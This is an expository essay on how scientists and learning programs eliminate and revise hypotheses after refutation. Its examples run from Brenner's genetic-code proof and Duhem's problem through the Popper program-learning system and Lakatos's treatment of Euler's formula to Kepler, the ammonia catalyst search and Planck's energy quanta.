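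The physicist George Gamow proposed a code in which the triplets overlap. In a fully overlapping code, each triplet shares two letters with the next, so the five letters ACGTA contain ACG, CGT and GTA and specify three amino acids. In the Web of Stories interview *Overlapping triplet code*, Brenner credited Francis Crick with showing that Gamow's own version did not fit known proteins. But every other way of assigning triplets to amino acids still had to be ruled out. Even if every triplet stands for exactly one amino acid, there are 20⁶⁴ assignments, or about 2 × 10⁸³. Brenner recalled a computer specialist's estimate that a machine a million times more powerful than those of the time would have had to start in the last days of Rome to finish by then.

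Brenner noticed that overlap restricts which amino acids can be neighbours, whatever the assignment. Two neighbouring amino acids take up four letters, which can be arranged in only 4⁴ = 256 ways. There are 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. Too few protein sequences were known to check directly whether all 400 occur, so at first he could show only that the known sequences made such a restriction unlikely.

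Brenner's 1957 proof needed less data. Project Biodiversify's *Dr. Sydney Brenner* (2020) outlines the counting argument. The triplet ACG can be followed only by CGA, CGC, CGG or CGT, because the next triplet must begin with CG. Likewise, only four triplets can come before it. An amino acid with one triplet can therefore have at most four different amino acids on each side. An amino acid with two triplets can have at most eight on each side, and so on.

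This gives a minimum number of triplets for each amino acid. For example, an amino acid that is directly followed by 13 different amino acids in known proteins needs at least four triplets, since three would allow only 12. No triplet can stand for two amino acids, so the minimums can be added. If every amino acid could follow every other, each would need five triplets, for a total of 100. The known sequences were incomplete and gave a smaller total, but still more than the 64 triplets available. This refuted every fully overlapping triplet code without testing any particular assignment of triplets to amino acids.

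The same count does not exclude codes in which neighbouring triplets share only one letter. In such a code, 16 triplets could follow any given triplet, so two triplets per amino acid would be enough to allow every possible neighbour. The 20 amino acids would then need only 40 of the 64 triplets.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Brenner's proof against overlapping codes also relied on the background assumption that different species use the same code, because he combined protein sequences from several species to get his total.

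The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that this is a general problem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else interferes. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment of 1850, which found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles predicted the opposite. But the prediction also depended on Newton's account of how water attracts the particles, so a defender of the particle theory could have changed that account and still held that light consists of particles.

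The practical reply is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Suppose a yeast strain that is missing a gene does not grow even with added tryptophan. This counts against the hypothesis that the gene is needed only for making tryptophan. But the nutrient mixture may be bad, the tryptophan may not be getting into the cells, or someone may have used the wrong strain. A biologist can grow normal yeast in the same mixture, give tryptophan to another strain already known to need it, and check the first strain's DNA. If all these checks pass, the hypothesis is the most likely source of the failure. The checks depend on assumptions too, so they never strictly prove the hypothesis false, but those assumptions have often passed many other tests.

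Another approach is to find a test that does not need the doubtful assumption. In a fully overlapping code, each letter belongs to three triplets, so changing one letter would usually change up to three neighbouring amino acids. Heinz-Günter Wittmann, and separately Akira Tsugita and Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat, chemically altered the genetic material of tobacco mosaic virus. Usually only one amino acid changed, and when two did, they were not neighbours. This was evidence against fully overlapping codes and also against codes in which neighbouring triplets share only one letter. Because the evidence came from a single virus, it did not depend on whether other species use the same code.

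Assumptions that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. Adam was probably mistaken when it identified a gene called BCY1 as making the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 nutrients it tried affected growth as predicted, and the odds against such a result by chance were more than 10,000 to 1. But earlier experiments had shown that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the differences in growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, and repeating the experiments would not have revealed the omission. A similar omission could also make a true hypothesis look wrong.

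### How random errors add up

A true hypothesis can also fail a test by chance, even when every assumption is correct. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the probability that it survives 20 independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Finding one hypothesis among a million by halving takes 20 answers, so with this error rate the search will end at a wrong hypothesis nearly two times in three. Halving is fragile because it uses the fewest possible answers, so every one has to be right. A few extra tests of the last survivor would often show that an answer was wrong, but not which one.

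An investigator can reduce the risk by repeating tests, by demanding stronger evidence before rejecting a hypothesis, or by keeping rejected hypotheses for later review.

| When to reject a hypothesis | Chance that a true one survives 20 tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| After one failed run | 36% | Many true hypotheses lost |
| After two failed runs of the same test, out of up to three | 86% | About 42 runs instead of 20 |
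| After one result that a true hypothesis would give only 0.1% of the time | 98% | More false hypotheses survive |
| After failing more than three of the 20 tests | 98% | Every candidate may need nearly all the tests |

Repetition works well when errors are rare and independent. King and colleagues put the noise in their first robot's growth measurements at about 25 per cent. If each reading had a 25 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, and each test were decided by the majority of three readings, a true hypothesis would have only a 3 per cent chance of surviving 20 tests. Using 25 readings per test would raise this to 93 per cent, provided that the errors were independent. But much of the robot's noise came from contamination between plates, which can spoil several readings together. Adam's designers spread the repeats across each plate in a balanced pattern, so that differences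 between parts of the plate would not favour either strain.

A stricter threshold needs no extra runs, but it makes false hypotheses harder to reject. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts a value that is wrong by three times the typical random error of the measurement. A test that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true hypotheses will reject this false one 91 per cent of the time. Lowering the rate of wrongful rejections to 0.1 per cent reduces that figure to 46 per cent.

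When a hypothesis must show a positive result to stay on the list, strictness has the opposite effect and can exclude correct hypotheses. Published work shows that Adam's hypothesis that the gene MEU1 codes for a certain enzyme was correct, but Adam's evidence for it missed the 5 per cent threshold because chance would produce a result that good 14 per cent of the time. A threshold of 1 per cent would also have excluded a correct hypothesis about the gene FMS1 and one of the three lysine candidates that the researchers later supported by direct measurement.

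Keeping rejected hypotheses takes little effort, but reviewing them takes more. One simple way to choose which to reconsider is to count failures. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time, a true hypothesis will fail at most three of 20 tests 98 per cent of the time. A false hypothesis that has an even chance of failing each test will do as well only about 0.13 per cent of the time. Among a million such false hypotheses, that would still leave about 1,300 to re-examine.

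A record of why each hypothesis was rejected also helps with errors that repeating a test cannot correct. If a batch of nutrients turns out to be bad, the investigator can restore and retest every hypothesis that failed only in tests using that batch.

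## Revising the hypotheses after a refutation

A failed test rules out the hypothesis being tested. The way it failed can also rule out untested hypotheses and suggest what to change.

### Too strong or too weak

The hypothesis "all solids conduct electricity" implies that glass conducts electricity, which is false. "All materials conduct electricity" implies everything that the first hypothesis implies, so it is also false. One hypothesis is *stronger* than another if it implies everything the other does and more. So when a hypothesis implies something false, every stronger hypothesis implies the same falsehood.

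A hypothesis can also be too weak. "Copper and iron conduct" is true, but it does not account for silver. "Copper conducts" is weaker, so it cannot account for silver either. Silver refutes these hypotheses only if each is meant to list every conductor.

Kawasaki and colleagues give both arguments in general form. Identification by enumeration doesn't use them and would test each of these hypotheses in turn. But the arguments apply only when one hypothesis is stronger than the other. "All liquids conduct" is neither stronger nor weaker than "all metals conduct", so oil, which refutes the claim about liquids, has no bearing on the claim about metals.

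### Storing the survivors by their boundaries

In 1977 the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell used differences in strength to keep track of all surviving hypotheses without listing them. The learner stores only the strongest and weakest survivors. For rules that classify objects, a stronger rule accepts more objects, so Mitchell called stronger rules more general and weaker rules more specific. He called the set of survivors a *version space*, which *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) describes as a broad framework that can lead to many specific methods.

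The 256 possible rules for the cards of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin show how this works.

| Card | Fits? | Most specific survivor | Most general survivors | Number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red circles, one border | yes | two red circles with one border | any card | 16 |
| Two green squares, one border | no | two red circles with one border | red; circles | 12 |
| Three red squares, one border | yes | red with one border | red | 2 |

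The green card differs from the first card in colour and shape, so the true rule must require red, circles or both. The third card fits although it has three squares, so the rule cannot fix the number or the shape. As *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) explains, an example that fits moves the specific boundary outwards, and one that does not fit moves the general boundary inwards. Every rule between the boundaries survives, because it accepts whatever the most specific rule accepts, including all the cards that fit, and rejects whatever some most general rule rejects, including all the cards that do not fit. The boundaries also show which card to try next, in this case a red card with two borders, which would separate the last two rules.

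With 20 features instead of four, the first card would leave 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, and each boundary would still consist of one rule. But the general boundary can grow quickly. Suppose ten cards do not fit, and each differs from the first card in a separate pair of features. A most general rule must then fix one feature from each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules.

Mitchell's method, like identification by enumeration, needs error-free examples because each example permanently removes hypotheses, as *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* points out.

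### Finding the false rule in a theory

Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System kept one theory at a time and repaired it. Shapiro based the method on Popper's conjectures and refutations (*An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, 1981). A theory is a set of if–then rules that can run as a program. The system receives facts, each marked true or false, and checks whether the theory implies the true ones and none of the false ones. Sammut describes the steps in *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*.

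If the theory implies something false, at least one of its rules is false. Shapiro's procedure for finding a false rule is called *contradiction backtracing*. Suppose a theory contains the rules "whatever lives in the sea is a fish" and "every fish has gills", and the fact that whales live in the sea. It implies that whales have gills, which is false. The system goes back through the proof and checks whether whales are fish. They are not, so the mistake lies in the steps that led to that statement. The system then checks whether whales live in the sea. They do, so the rule that whatever lives in the sea is a fish has produced a false statement from a true one, and the system deletes it. If whales had been fish, the rule about gills would have been the false one.

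After each answer, the system follows one branch of the proof, so it checks only the statements along a single path. This solves a small version of Duhem's problem, which is that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. The method works because someone can answer the questions about the intermediate steps. In a real experiment, answering such questions is often impossible.

After the deletion, the theory may be too weak to imply, for example, that cod are fish. Shapiro's system looks for a replacement rule using a *refinement operator*, a procedure that produces weaker versions of rules the system has already refuted. One such version is "whatever lives in the sea and has scales is a fish". Whales do not refute this rule, but sea snakes do, so it will need refining again. Moray eels are fish without scales, so the theory will also need another rule to cover them. The system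 continues until the theory agrees with all the facts so far, and then takes the next fact.

A refinement operator can add a condition, replace a variable with something more specific, or make two variables equal. Kawasaki and colleagues give a sequence of refinements that uses all three and ends with a correct program for joining two lists. It starts from a contradiction, which implies every statement and is therefore the strongest possible hypothesis. The next hypothesis is that joining any list X to any list Y can give any list Z. This is far too strong, and the later steps weaken it into two rules:

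- If X is empty, Z is the same as Y. Here "empty" replaces the variable X, and Z and Y become equal.
- If X begins with some element, Z begins with the same element, on condition that the rest of Z is what results from joining the rest of X to Y.

Shapiro proved that, with a sufficiently general refinement operator, the system identifies the correct theory in the limit, in Gold's sense. But such an operator produces an enormous number of refinements, and Sammut considers the lack of an efficient way to search them the method's main practical weakness. Kawasaki and colleagues proposed starting from an existing program for a similar task. Since that program may be too strong in some respects and too weak in others, their method can both weaken and strengthen it.

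### A program called Popper

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced a system that they named Popper after the philosopher. When a candidate fails, Popper does not repair it. Instead, it uses the failure to remove other candidates from the hypothesis space. It works in a cycle of three stages:

1. Generate a candidate program that satisfies all the constraints so far.
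2. Test it on examples of right and wrong answers.
3. If it fails, add constraints that exclude related programs that must also fail.

Popper compares the form of programs to decide which are related. If a program misses a right answer, adding a condition to one of its rules cannot fix it, because a condition can only remove answers. Adding an alternative rule can only add answers, so it cannot fix a program that gives a wrong one.

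Cropper and Morel illustrate this with the task of finding the last element of a list. The examples are words treated as lists of letters. The right answers are "a" for *laura* and "e" for *penelope*, and the wrong answers are "m" for *emma* and "e" for *james*. In a simplified space of eight programs, the search goes as follows:

| | What the program returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first element | Tested: misses both right answers |
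| 2 | The first element, if the list is empty | Skipped: adds a condition to 1 |
| 3 | The second element | Tested: gives "m" for *emma* |
| 4 | The first element of the reversed list | Tested: passes |
| 5 | The first element, if it is also the first element of the reversed list | Skipped: adds a condition to 1 |
| 6 | The second element, or the first element of the reversed list | Skipped: adds an alternative to 3 |
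| 7 | The second element, or the third | Skipped: adds an alternative to 3 |
| 8 | The second-to-last element, or the last element of the list without its first | Not needed |

Three tests are enough. In both *laura* and *penelope*, the second letter happens to match the last, so only a wrong answer could refute program 3.

Popper uses a further constraint when a program gets no right answers, as program 1 does. If a larger program includes "the first element" as one of several independent alternatives, removing that alternative would leave a shorter program that does the same job. Popper can skip the larger program because it looks for the shortest solution, trying short programs before long ones.

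Cropper and Morel proved that these constraints never remove the shortest correct program. If the space contains a program that fits all the examples, Popper will find a shortest one, as long as every candidate eventually stops running. The search is therefore exhaustive even though it leaves most candidates untested. In practice, the researchers stopped any program that ran for more than a tenth of a second on an example and counted it as a failure, so a correct but slow program could be rejected.

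One experiment measured how much the constraints help by comparing Popper with a version that excluded only the exact program that had just failed. Both versions attempted ten list tasks, with ten positive and ten negative examples for each task and a five-minute limit.

| Task | With learned constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Are the first three elements the same? | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
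| Is this element in the list? | 0.4 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Are all the elements even? | 4 seconds | 159 seconds |
| Find the last element | 2 seconds | no solution in 300 seconds |
| Is the list in order? | 23 seconds | no solution in 300 seconds |

Finding the last element was harder here than in the small example because the programs could not reverse a list. They needed a rule that refers to itself: the last element is the only element if there is just one, and otherwise the last element of the list that remains after removing the first. Popper solved all ten tasks with at least 98 per cent accuracy on new examples, while the version without learned constraints solved four. In another experiment, in which the systems learned a strategy for moving a robot across a grid, Popper was about 40 times faster on average.

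This is good evidence that the constraints help, because the two versions were otherwise the same. It does not show that Popper is the best way to learn such programs. Metagol, an older system, took 0.7 seconds to learn a program that finds the last element, although it failed on several other tasks.

Popper can exclude more programs if it knows which part of a candidate caused the failure. *Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (Morel and Cropper, 2021) gives the example of a chemist whose recipe fills a vial with one substance, fills the same vial with another, then mixes the contents. The chemist can conclude from the failure alone that adding steps to this recipe will not help. If the chemist also realises that a full vial cannot be filled again, they can rule out every recipe that fills the same vial twice. Morel and Cropper proved that identifying a smaller failing part always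 lets Popper exclude more programs. The analysis takes time, but in their experiments it could greatly reduce the total learning time.

Removing whole families of hypotheses also makes errors in the examples more harmful. If someone mistakenly lists "r" as a right answer for *laura*, Popper rejects the correct program because it doesn't give that answer. Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, built a version that applies the constraints less strictly and accepts programs that fail on some examples. It usually handled wrong examples better, but it was slower and no longer guaranteed to find the best program.

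### Keeping the inputs that caused failures

*Counterexample-guided program synthesis* collects the inputs on which earlier candidate programs failed and requires every later candidate to handle them. A generator proposes a program, and a checker looks for an input on which it gives the wrong result. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers. The generator proposes "return the first number", and the checker finds that this fails on (1, 2). The next candidate, "return the second number", handles that input but fails on (2, 1). The generator then proposes "return the first number if it is larger, and otherwise the second", and the checker finds no failure. If each number has 32 binary digits, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, but the search needed only two counterexamples. Finding no failure proves the final program correct only if the checker covers all inputs, not just a sample.

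### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

When a claim fails, mathematicians can also look for the mistake in its proof to guide the revision. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this process in *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. His main example was Leonhard Euler's formula for *polyhedra*, solids with flat faces, which is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

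Lakatos started from a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. For a cube, it goes as follows:

1. Remove one face and stretch the remaining surface flat. There are now five faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each face to divide it into triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face. The total stays at 1.
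4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Adding back the face removed at the start gives 2.

A cube with a cubical hollow inside it has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response, which Lakatos called *monster-barring*, is to redefine "polyhedron". If a polyhedron is a surface instead of a solid, the hollow cube consists of two polyhedra, and the formula holds for each. The new definition doesn't prevent other counterexamples. Two triangular pyramids that touch at one corner form a connected surface with 7 − 12 + 8 = 3, so a defender of the formula has to change the definition again.

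Another response is to restrict the claim to a class that seems safe, such as *convex* polyhedra, which have no hollows or dents. The restricted claim is true but excludes many solids that satisfy the formula. Pushing a pyramid-shaped dent into one face of a cube replaces that face with four triangles that meet at a new corner. The new solid is not convex, but it has 9 corners, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

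Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube fails at step 1 because removing one of its outer faces leaves a separate inner surface, so what remains cannot be stretched flat in one piece. The revised theorem applies only to polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. This excludes the hollow cube but keeps the dented one.

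A different counterexample, a small cube in the middle of the top face of a large one, shows that the proof needs another condition. The rest of that top face is a square ring. The solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Step 1 works, because the surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. Step 2 fails, because a line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The theorem therefore also has to exclude faces with holes in them.

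Sometimes a step in a proof is wrong although the theorem is right. If step 3 allowed the removal of any triangle, taking one from the middle would remove a face but no edges or corners, and the total would fall to 0. The cube still satisfies the formula, so only the proof needs to change. The step must remove triangles from the outside, in an order that keeps the remaining ones properly connected. The proof of the four-colour theorem also depended on many revisions of this kind, in the rules for showing that its list of cases was complete.

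Lakatos told this story as a classroom discussion that rearranges the history, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that mathematicians usually follow it. He also described a case involving infinite sums. In 1821 Cauchy argued that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions in 1826 and restricted his own work to a safer kind of series. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the hidden assumption in the proof, which was that the sums approach their limit at a similar rate everywhere. This condition is now called *uniform convergence*.

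### Recognising an ad hoc repair

A repair is *ad hoc* if it does nothing except protect a hypothesis from a particular refutation. A useful test, from Popper's work, is whether the revised claim forbids anything the old one allowed.

In Wason's game, the experimenter's "yes" to 1, 4, 9 refuted "rising by equal steps". A player could switch to "rising by equal steps, or 1, 4, 9". This agrees with the old rule about every other triple, so any new test that refuted it would also refute the old rule. "Any three rising numbers" accepts 1, 4, 9 too, but it also implies that 1, 2, 10 fits. A "no" to 1, 2, 10 would refute this rule but not the old one.

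Restricting a claim never passes this test, because a restricted claim rules out less than the original. Even the conditions Lakatos took from Cauchy's proof fail it, but they are justified because the proof shows that the formula holds whenever they are met. An empirical hypothesis has no such proof, so a restriction needs other support, such as a successful new prediction.

A broader version of Euler's formula passes the test. If a surface is in one piece, has *g* holes through it and has no holes in its faces, then V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*. A picture frame with one opening must therefore give 0, and one with two openings must give −2, whereas the original formula gives 2 for both. The new formula also works for the hollow cube, where applying it to each of the two separate surfaces gives 2 + 2 = 4.

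Urbain Le Verrier made two repairs that were not ad hoc, because astronomers could search for the planets he proposed, but only the first was right. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet to explain an unexpected shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found it, and general relativity later explained the shift.

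A repair that looks ad hoc can turn out to be right. In some forms of radioactive decay, energy seemed to disappear. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying it away, and he feared that nobody could ever detect it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected the particle, now called the neutrino, in 1956.

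## What to do when every listed hypothesis has failed

Sometimes a search refutes every hypothesis on its list. If the player in Wason's game had considered only the four original rules, the "yes" to 1, 4, 9 would have refuted the last of them. Unless a background assumption is at fault (Duhem's problem), an empty list means that the hypothesis space did not contain the truth. The investigator then has to enlarge the space, and there are usually endless ways to do so.

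The failures can help researchers choose among these ways. Johannes Kepler used the size and pattern of an error to find the shape of Mars's orbit. Chemists at the German company BASF followed up a sample that worked better than expected. In the physics of heat radiation, a proof showed which shared assumption was wrong.

### Kepler's orbit of Mars

Astronomers before Kepler built planetary orbits out of circles. In 1600 Kepler began working on the orbit of Mars with the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose observations were accurate to about two arc minutes. An arc minute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about 30 arc minutes wide.

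Kepler's first candidate was a circle with the Sun some way from its centre. On the other side of the centre was the *equant*, a point from which Mars would appear to move at a constant rate. In Ptolemy's model, the Earth and the equant were at equal distances from the centre, but Kepler let the ratio of the Sun's distance to the equant's vary. He fitted the model to four observations from times when Mars was opposite the Sun in the sky, because Mars then lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. No formula gave the answer, so he adjusted the model by trial and error, at least 70 times by his own count. He then tested it on eight other observations. Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) give an average error of less than one arc minute and a largest error of just over two.

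Kepler's model of Mars's orbit gave the right directions but the wrong distances. It put the centre of the circle a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. When Kepler worked out Mars's distance from the Sun by triangulation, he found that the centre should be about halfway. But moving it there made the directions wrong by up to eight arc minutes. No position of the centre gave both the right directions and the right distances, so Kepler had to abandon the circle, the equant or both.

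The false model predicted directions so well because it approximates an ellipse. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) gives 5 to 3 as the best ratio for this purpose between the Sun's distance from the centre and the equant's. That puts the centre 5/8 (0.625) of the way from the Sun to the equant, close to where Kepler's trials had put it. Kepler kept using the model to calculate directions, although he knew it was false.

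Eight arc minutes is about a quarter of the moon's width. Astronomers before Brahe measured positions to within about ten arc minutes, so they would not have detected the error in their data. Kepler wrote that these eight minutes alone had led to "a total reformation of astronomy".

He dropped the equant first, because he saw no physical reason why a planet should keep a steady pace around an empty point. He supposed instead that the Sun drives the planets and that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. This was hard to calculate, so he used an approximation now called the *area rule*: the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He then tried different orbit shapes with this rule. The table gives the errors one-eighth and three-eighths of the way round, starting from the point farthest from the Sun.

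| Shape of orbit | Narrowing at each side, for a radius of 100,000 | Error at one-eighth | Error at three-eighths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | +8′ 21″ | −8′ 1″ |
| Oval | 858 | −8′ | +7′ 30″ |
| Ellipse | 429 | about 0 | about 0 |

When Kepler assumed a circular orbit, his calculations had Mars moving too fast near the two ends of the orbit and too slowly along the sides. Under the area rule, the time a planet spends in part of its orbit is proportional to the area that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out there. A narrower orbit has less area at the sides, so Mars would pass through them sooner. The pattern of the error therefore showed Kepler that the orbit should be narrower. Triangulation also put Mars inside the circle at the sides, but it was too imprecise to show how far inside.

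Kepler next tried an egg-shaped oval, which he approximated by an ellipse to simplify the calculations. The errors were about the same size as before but in the opposite direction. If the error changes in proportion to the narrowing, the figures at one-eighth of the way round give a correct narrowing of 858 × 8.35/(8.35 + 8) = 438, and those at three-eighths give 443. The data were uncertain enough that Kepler could treat the opposite errors as equal and take half of 858, which is 429.

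Kepler also found a rule for Mars's distance from the Sun at every point of this orbit and checked it against his triangulated distances, a test that did not depend on the area rule. The ellipse then predicted 28 of Brahe's observations with an average error under three arc minutes and a maximum under six. The standard tables of the time had been wrong by almost five degrees in 1593.

Brahe's observations alone did not single out the ellipse. According to Kepler's biography on MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, a slightly different curve with "puffy cheeks" also fits them. Kepler rejected that curve because of a mistake in his calculation. He preferred the ellipse, which was the right curve, partly because he could explain it with a mistaken theory of a magnetic force between the Sun and the planet.

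Kepler told this story in *Astronomia nova* (1609) as a series of failures. Letters and other documents support the main sequence, from circle to oval to ellipse. In July 1603, while struggling with the oval, he wrote to the astronomer David Fabricius that the geometry would be easy if the figure were a perfect ellipse. By early 1605 he had finished 51 chapters of the book and still had not found the answer.

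Historians do not accept the book as a faithful record of Kepler's reasoning, and he never claimed that it was. In the book, he turns to physical causes only after the circle with an equant has failed, but Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, shows that Kepler had looked for them from the start. Before finishing the work on the circle, Kepler had also found that the Earth's motion needs the same kind of correction as the other planets'. The book presents this finding later, as a reason for turning to physics. Voelkel argues that Kepler chose this order to persuade astronomers who objected to physics in their subject. The historian William Donahue, whom Kepler's Discovery quotes, concluded that triangulation was too imprecise to have determined the orbit. Kepler calculated one table of positions from the ellipse and presented it as if it came from triangulation.

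### The search for an ammonia catalyst

In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. His best *catalysts*, substances that speed up a reaction without being consumed, were osmium and uranium. BASF wanted to make ammonia for fertiliser on an industrial scale, but osmium was very rare, and traces of oxygen or water spoiled uranium. In his Nobel lecture, Bosch (1932), who led the project, described the broad series of experiments that followed.

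Alwin Mittasch directed the search for a replacement. His team tested small samples in many pressure tubes at once, working through the metals and their compounds. The usual figures are about 2,500 substances in 6,500 tests by early 1912 and about 20,000 tests by the early 1920s.

Iron was cheap, but it seemed already refuted because several chemists, including Haber, had tried it and obtained too little ammonia for practical use. In November 1909, the team tested a sample of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in northern Sweden. It gave a surprisingly good yield, although purer iron had done badly.

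Something in the ore might be helping the iron, or something in the supposedly pure iron might be harming it. The chemists could test these explanations separately by adding other substances to very pure iron. Both effects turned out to be real. *Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia*, a December 1910 patent application by Bosch, Mittasch and colleagues, lists 29 elements whose compounds improve iron as a catalyst and 11 that poison it. As little as 0.2 per cent of aluminium oxide could raise the yield considerably. A small amount of sulphur could stop the reaction almost completely, but adding magnesia could overcome this effect.

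The patent also confirms the original anomaly, since magnetite free from arsenic and sulphur gave much more ammonia than a catalyst made from pure iron oxide. But pure iron could also work. A related patent by Bosch and Mittasch, *Catalytic production of ammonia*, refers to a process that uses chemically pure iron prepared at a fairly low temperature. The earlier failures had therefore ruled out only particular samples of iron, prepared in particular ways.

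The ore changed the hypothesis space from single substances to mixtures. With 60 elements, there are 60 single candidates but 34,220 combinations of three, before counting different proportions. The ore also suggested that one ingredient should be iron, which reduces the combinations of three to 1,711.

The move from single metals to iron mixtures followed a clue, but the possible additives were tested systematically, one after another. Mittasch also had a clue besides the ore. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he had previously worked on nitrides, compounds of nitrogen with another element, and knew that certain stable oxides help them form. He supposed that the catalyst briefly became a nitride during the reaction, so he had a reason to try adding oxides to a metal whether or not the ore had worked.

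One of the team's catalysts, 98 per cent iron and 2 per cent aluminium oxide, produced a gas with more than 8 per cent ammonia at 200 atmospheres and kept working for weeks. The search eventually led to a mixture of iron with aluminium and potassium oxides. It was not strictly exhaustive, though the encyclopedia entry calls it that, because ingredients can be mixed in endlessly many proportions. This hardly mattered to BASF, which needed a catalyst that was cheap and good enough and did not have to prove that no better one existed.

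### A proof that energy comes in steps

A closed oven at a steady temperature fills with radiation whose mixture of frequencies depends only on the temperature. Physicists call this *black-body radiation*. Classical physics treated it as a collection of vibrations, each of which could have any amount of energy. In equilibrium, every vibration should then have the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Since there is no highest frequency, there are infinitely many vibrations, and the oven should contain infinite energy.

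In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found a formula that matched the measurements. His derivation allowed a vibration of frequency ν (nu) to have only the energies 0, *h*ν, 2*h*ν, 3*h*ν and so on, where *h* is another constant. The average energy of a vibration is then *h*ν/(e^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1). When *h*ν equals *kT*, this is 0.58 *kT*. When *h*ν is ten times *kT*, it is only 0.00045 *kT*. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total energy is finite. Darrigol, in *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum*, describes a dispute over whether Planck himself believed the energy steps were real.

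This showed that energy steps could explain the radiation, but a less drastic change to classical physics might explain it too. Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, argues that Paul Ehrenfest in 1911 and Henri Poincaré in 1912 eliminated that possibility by reasoning in the other direction, from the radiation to the energies. Their main assumption was that the radiation consists of many parts that exchange energy and have reached equilibrium, so that what we observe is the most probable arrangement. They did not assume whether the energies were continuous or came in steps.

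In modern notation, Poincaré's argument gives each possible energy *E* a weight. A forbidden energy has weight zero, and in classical physics the weights form a continuous curve. At temperature *T*, the probability of an energy is proportional to its weight times e^(−*E*/*kT*). Let *Z* be the sum of these products over all energies. If we know the average energy at every temperature, we can calculate *Z* apart from a constant factor, and from *Z* we can recover the weights. Planck's formula gives:

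*Z* = 1/(1 − e^(−*h*ν/*kT*)) = 1 + e^(−*h*ν/*kT*) + e^(−2*h*ν/*kT*) + e^(−3*h*ν/*kT*) + …

The terms correspond only to the energies 0, *h*ν, 2*h*ν, 3*h*ν and so on, all with equal weight. Like Brenner's proof about overlapping codes, this excludes a whole class of hypotheses at once.

Other formulas besides Planck's also fitted the measurements, however, so Poincaré and, more thoroughly, Ehrenfest also tried a weaker premise, that the total energy of the radiation is finite. If a vibration could have any energy down to zero, with weights that vary smoothly, its average energy would remain comparable to *kT* however high its frequency, and the total would again be infinite. A finite total therefore requires a discontinuity at zero, meaning a nonzero probability that a vibration has exactly zero energy, but it does not establish all of Planck's energy steps.

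Norton reads these arguments as eliminative induction over a very broad class, which includes every way of assigning weights to energies. He thinks their main advantage is that the risk of error lies in stated assumptions, which physicists can investigate. One assumption is that the radiation consists of many parts. Einstein's work of 1909 supported it by implying that radiation without such parts would violate the second law of thermodynamics when in contact with an ordinary gas. The British physicist James Jeans questioned another assumption, proposing that the radiation had not reached equilibrium. He could not find a classical mechanism that gave the observed spectrum, let alone the same spectrum for every material. He eventually abandoned the idea and became a leading supporter of quantum theory.

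McCoy's objection, that nobody has justified the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, applies here too. Broadening the class does not remove the objection, because a class certain to contain the truth would be too broad for the evidence to narrow to one answer. An earlier round of elimination could justify a narrower class, but that round would have needed a justified class too, and so on without end. McCoy thinks that judging the risk that the truth lies outside the class requires serious attempts to develop theories outside it. Jeans made such an attempt and failed, which supports Norton's case but cannot show that nobody else would have succeeded.

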